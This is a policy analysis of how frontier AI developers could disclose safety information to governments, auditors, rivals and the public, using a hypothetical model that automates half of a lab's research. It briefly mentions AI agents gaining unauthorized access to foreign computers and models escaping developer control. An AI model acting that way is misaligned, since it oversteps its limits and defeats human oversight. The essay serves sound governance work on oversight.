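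Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of subjects, modeled partly on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel limited to technical information about shared dangers, such as loss of control or theft by criminals. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side should gain an advantage from it. Officials would use the channel for routine messages too, so that it would work in an emergency.

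China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI hotline after the 2024 talks because earlier crisis channels had worked poorly. In February 2023, for example, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will not produce results without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

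Governments also can't share incidents they don't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. On this view, the United States and China can't warn each other without mandatory domestic reporting, which critics fear will help China.

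The American state laws provide only part of such a system. California may share the reports it receives with the federal government but does not have to. Triolo thinks the most likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in the other country. California defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that such a break-in could go unreported.

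## Who should see what: weighing accountability against competition

A government can't warn a rival state about an AI accident, or penalize the company responsible, until it knows what happened. A developer is accountable only if someone can detect its failures, judge how serious they are and impose consequences.

Each audience for AI disclosures has weaknesses. Customers and voters can punish a company, but few can judge a technical report. Rival developers can judge one better than almost anyone, but they benefit from a competitor's embarrassment and may copy what they read. Governments can impose the heaviest penalties but employ few AI experts. Auditors may have the expertise but can't impose fines.

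### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that make developers describe their training data. The paper does not discuss safety disclosures, but rules that require them can have the same gaps.

A specification gap exists when a law requires information that can't serve the law's purpose. California's training-data summaries, for example, don't have to show an illustrator whether a developer used her drawings. To find out, she would need to be able to submit a drawing and get a yes or no. That answer would reveal far less to competitors than a full list of the data, so closing this gap doesn't always mean publishing more. The state frontier laws have a specification gap for pacing because they don't require a developer to say when it would stop.

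Disclosure rules are poorly enforced when nobody checks what companies disclose. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of foods and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin content. Regulators abandoned random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Competitors did some of the enforcement themselves. The juice company POM Wonderful, for instance, sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice. A rival AI developer would also have the expertise and motive to expose a false safety claim. Confidential reporting gives up this advantage of public disclosure, because rivals cannot see the claims.

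Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, yet predatory lending continues. After a law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by warning that every new model might be dangerous, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

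### A model that does its own research

Suppose a leading developer discovers on January 1 that an unreleased model can do half the work of its research staff. It plans to release the model on July 1. One rival is two months behind, and another is 18 months behind.

The discovery matters because such a model could speed up the creation of its successors while people check less of the work. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but little evidence that this has sped up progress so far. Anthropic's own tests suggest a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Outsiders can't settle whether progress has sped up, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

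Lawmakers may soon have to decide who should learn of such a discovery. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 26, 2026) reports on a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. The group had described one way to do this in an August blueprint for federal law.

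### Publishing everything, or a redacted version

If the leader had to publish its finding immediately, everyone would learn of it in early January. The close rival would discover that it was two months behind a company whose lead might be about to grow. In the one-shot race models, both companies would then cut safety unless they had already agreed on a limit. The distant rival would learn that the achievement was possible, which might persuade its investors or its government to spend more. That rival might also conclude that it could catch up only through theft or a poorly tested shortcut.

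Only full publication prevents officials and auditors from burying the finding. Employees who knew the published figure was false could also say so. But publication gives nobody the power to stop the model, and it could penalize a company for looking closely at its own research. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research, but also want policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies. Publishing a broad trend a few times a year would fit both aims better than announcing each advance.

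Developers make the first decision about what to redact, within the legal limits described earlier. Current laws also tie most publication to a model's release. The AI Systems Transparency Act, which four senators introduced in September 2026, would likewise require companies to update their disclosures when they release or substantially change a model, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

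In the example, the public would read about the model in July, perhaps in a report that redacts the share of research it can do. The close rival would probably have reached the same point in March, so the report would cause little alarm. The distant rival would learn roughly what kind of model it was chasing but not how to build one. But the leader would have used the model for six months before anyone outside could object. This form of disclosure protects competition fairly well but offers little accountability for what happens inside a company.

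A better rule would require narrower disclosures. A developer could state whether any of its models, released or not, had passed a defined level of research ability, and keep the test results and methods secret. Someone would have to verify the statement. Learning that a model had passed that level could still alarm rivals, but it would give them nothing to copy.

### Confidential reports to a government

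*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies mainly on confidential reports to track how much of developers' research is done by AI. Each developer would report to a federal regulator every three months, using measures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power running autonomous research and the share of results that a person reviewed. Developers would also have to report a major change within four business days of discovering it. The public would see summaries of only the safety, testing and oversight information.

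These duties would apply to companies that have trained or started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the test is spending rather than revenue, it would cover a well-funded newcomer with too little revenue to fall under the state laws' heaviest duties.

The regulator would know about the example model by about January 7. Neither rival would learn anything from the report itself, so neither would have a new reason to hurry or to hold back. The close rival would still have to guess at the leader's progress, and secrecy would not ease any fear that the leader had already automated its research.

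The regulator would also publish combined figures each year, and these could reveal more than intended because so few companies report. Suppose five developers each devote 20 percent of their research computing to autonomous work, and the leader then raises its share to 80 percent. The published average rises from 20 to 32 percent. A rival still at 20 percent can calculate that the other four now average 35 percent, so at least one of them has made a large advance. Publishing broad ranges instead of exact averages would reduce this problem.

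#### What officials would do with the information

Confidential reporting makes a developer accountable only if the regulator understands the report and is willing and able to act. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That money would help the government understand the reports, but would not make it more willing to act on them. A government that wants its own companies to beat China's might be pleased to learn that one of them had automated half its research, and if it decided to do nothing, the public would not know.

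The Trump administration has moved toward confidential reporting without settling this question. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to let agencies test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, as CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports. The tests are voluntary and concern cybersecurity. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, has said it is considering mandatory incident reports. He wants the government to be informed while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such reports would keep officials informed but would not necessarily lead to consequences for a developer.

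The legal power to act also differs widely between proposals. Under the August blueprint, senior officials could halt dangerous work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would also have to include their own conditions for stopping in their safety frameworks.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that sets a much higher bar. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if officials could foresee an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A model that could do half of a company's research would probably not qualify on that basis alone, even though it might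 make a later disaster more likely. Officials could therefore receive an accurate warning about such a model and have no power to act on it.

### Independent audits with a public verdict

An auditor can read everything and publish only a conclusion, as Illinois will require from 2028. In the example, an auditor that visited in October would learn about the model nine months late, and rivals would read its conclusion a few weeks later. If the leader passed, the close rival would learn that the leader had followed its own rules, but not how far it had advanced. Neither rival would gain a method to copy, and the distant rival would have little reason to respond.

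The leading developer could pass an audit even if its framework were useless. For example, automated research would not violate a framework that set no limit on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore separates compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework meets federal standards). Private auditors could eventually check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. If the federal standards were good, this would close the gap left by audits like those in Illinois, which don't check whether the framework itself is adequate.

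#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for work has a reason to go easy on it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that reputation counters this, because a single fraud can destroy an audit firm. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts. But fear for its reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving them. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

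Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. The payment could not depend on the result, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report that relays Reuters and Politico. But an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

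Experimental evidence suggests that changing auditors' incentives works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly selected a group of factories to receive auditors by lottery. A central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show which mattered most. Inspectors could recheck pollution with an instrument, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring an AI model's ability to do research.

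The August blueprint contains similar protections. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controls, auditors would rotate, and both private and government examiners would face limits on taking jobs at companies they had examined. Because few qualified auditors exist, the government would do all the audits at first. In the final stage, the developer would choose one private auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

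The blueprint would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer. This makes auditors more independent, but it can give one firm access to several developers' secrets. With a cap of 25 percent, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least four as clients. If there were only five such developers, the firm would hold the secrets of nearly the whole field, and a single leak could do great damage. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing having government employees do the audits, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That would end auditors' financial dependence on developers, but it would also put every developer's secrets in one place.

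Auditors will also need standards to audit against. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) noted that there were not yet any certified assessors or agreed measures of AI's ability to improve itself. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has since ordered working groups to draft audit standards and barred unregistered firms from auditing AI, and Virginia is studying a licensing system. Until standards exist, a public verdict on the example model would mostly reflect the auditor's opinion.

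### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in the company could learn about the model within days and see whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI, for example, introduced a mandatory test of its Astra model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before wider use inside the company. An embedded evaluator could ask staff that week whether they had skipped the test, while a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct this from records.

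Neither rival learns anything from an evaluator that reports only to the leader's board. If the evaluator may tell rivals that the leader has stayed within an agreed limit, the close rival can hold back with less fear of being left behind. The distant rival would probably behave much as it did before, unless it also gained something from the agreement. Letting the evaluator report to rivals in this way fits the pacing models best, but the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made in September include no agreed limit for evaluators to check.

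Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook or want to work there. The company may also restrict what they can see or end the arrangement. Even permanent access doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation models its proposed examiners on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, so they too could find problems without getting them fixed in time.

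### Access for rivals' safety teams

Developers could instead let safety researchers from competing companies test their internal models. These researchers know what to look for and would be hard to fool. If they had tested the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack, they might have noticed a problem that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results. But those models were already public, so the tests revealed little about who was ahead.

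In the example, the close rival's safety team would see the leader's discovery in January. Even if the team promised not to discuss it, their employer might guess what it was from their recommendations. The employer would then have the same reason to hurry as under full publication, but the public would know nothing about the discovery. The distant rival would learn no more than before unless it also had access. A rival with access could also exaggerate the faults it found, or train its own model on the answers of the leader's model.

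A bolder version would let rivals use the model for their own research. A developer would then gain less by automating its research first, because its rivals would benefit too. Followers could let the leader pay for that work and spend their money on something else, which might slow the field. In the short run, though, the distant rival would gain a powerful research tool 18 months early. More companies would reach the frontier, which increases the danger in most race models. The leader could also defeat the purpose by offering a weakened copy or charging too much. No developer has tried this arrangement, so there is no direct evidence of its effects.

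### Real-time, delayed and triggered disclosure

Delaying disclosure protects a developer's methods, because competitors may find the same technique themselves before the developer has to reveal it. But delay weakens agreements to slow down, because a developer that breaks one can get further ahead before its rivals find out. If developers had agreed to advance at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain a lead of one month of full-speed progress for every two months of secrecy. If rivals relied on a yearly audit that the developer published 30 days later, the lead could reach about six and a half months. A quarterly report shared with rivals would limit it to about six weeks, and a report within four business days would limit it to about three days.

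In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds a threshold that depends on how dangerous racing is. The Danish concrete sellers coordinated using figures about three months old, but their product hardly changed. An AI model that does its own research could change a great deal in that time. A sensible rule would therefore set a different delay for each kind of information. Rivals need to know quickly whether a developer has kept to a limit, but they don't need to know how it built its model.

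Real-time reports are more likely to be wrong than later ones. A surprising result may come from a faulty test, and a close rival that read about it immediately might hurry for no reason, as the United States did when it wrongly believed it trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. Early, uncertain findings do less harm in a confidential report to regulators, who can ask questions before they act.

A trigger makes companies report when something important happens instead of on a fixed date. Under American securities law, for example, listed companies generally have four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar public filing for AI incidents. The August blueprint uses the same deadline but keeps the filing confidential.

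If companies must file a report when a model passes a certain threshold, the report's existence reveals that the model has passed it, so it matters who knows about the report. If companies had to announce it publicly, a close rival would learn that the leader had passed the threshold. But as long as no announcement came, every company would have some assurance that no other had passed it. An announcement would be less alarming if the law also specified what had to happen next. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging companies that exceed one to move staff and computing power into safety work or into wider use of existing AI. The close rival would then learn that the leader was ahead but had a reason to slow down.

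A developer can avoid a trigger by never measuring how much research its model can do. The August blueprint addresses this by requiring the same measurements every quarter and penalizing companies that fail to keep records. It also promises not to penalize developers for a truthful disclosure alone. Triggers also need penalties for failing to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, but Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* found no penalty in it for developers that don't.

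### Matching content to audience

The table lists the audience that seems best for each kind of information. "Evidence" marks judgments supported by observed behavior, nearly always in another industry or in arms control. "Argument" marks judgments that rest on models or reasoning.

| Information | Anyone, including rivals | Government body | Auditor or embedded evaluator | Rivals' safety teams |
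|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models, including AI's share of research | Broad trends only, unless rivals have agreed on a limit (argument) | Yes, within days of a major change (argument) | Yes (argument) | Only to test for a specific danger (argument) |
| Training methods | No; publication helps others build on them (evidence: patents) | Only when needed to judge a risk (argument) | Only when needed, on the developer's premises (argument) | No (evidence: patents) |
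| Safeguards, tests and rules for stopping | Yes, in a standard format (evidence: AI developers have adopted one another's reporting practices) | Yes, unredacted (argument) | Yes, unredacted (argument) | Yes, except details that would help an attacker (argument) |
| Failures and incidents | Yes, once the developer has fixed any weakness an attacker could use (evidence: drug trials) | Yes, within days (argument) | Yes (argument) | Quickly, if their own models may share the fault (evidence: drug trials) |
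| Whether a developer has kept to a limit | Yes, as a frequent verdict without the underlying data (evidence: concrete prices, missile treaties) | Yes, with the supporting data (argument) | Yes, if the developer does not control the auditor's selection and pay (evidence: Gujarat factories) | The public verdict is enough (argument) |
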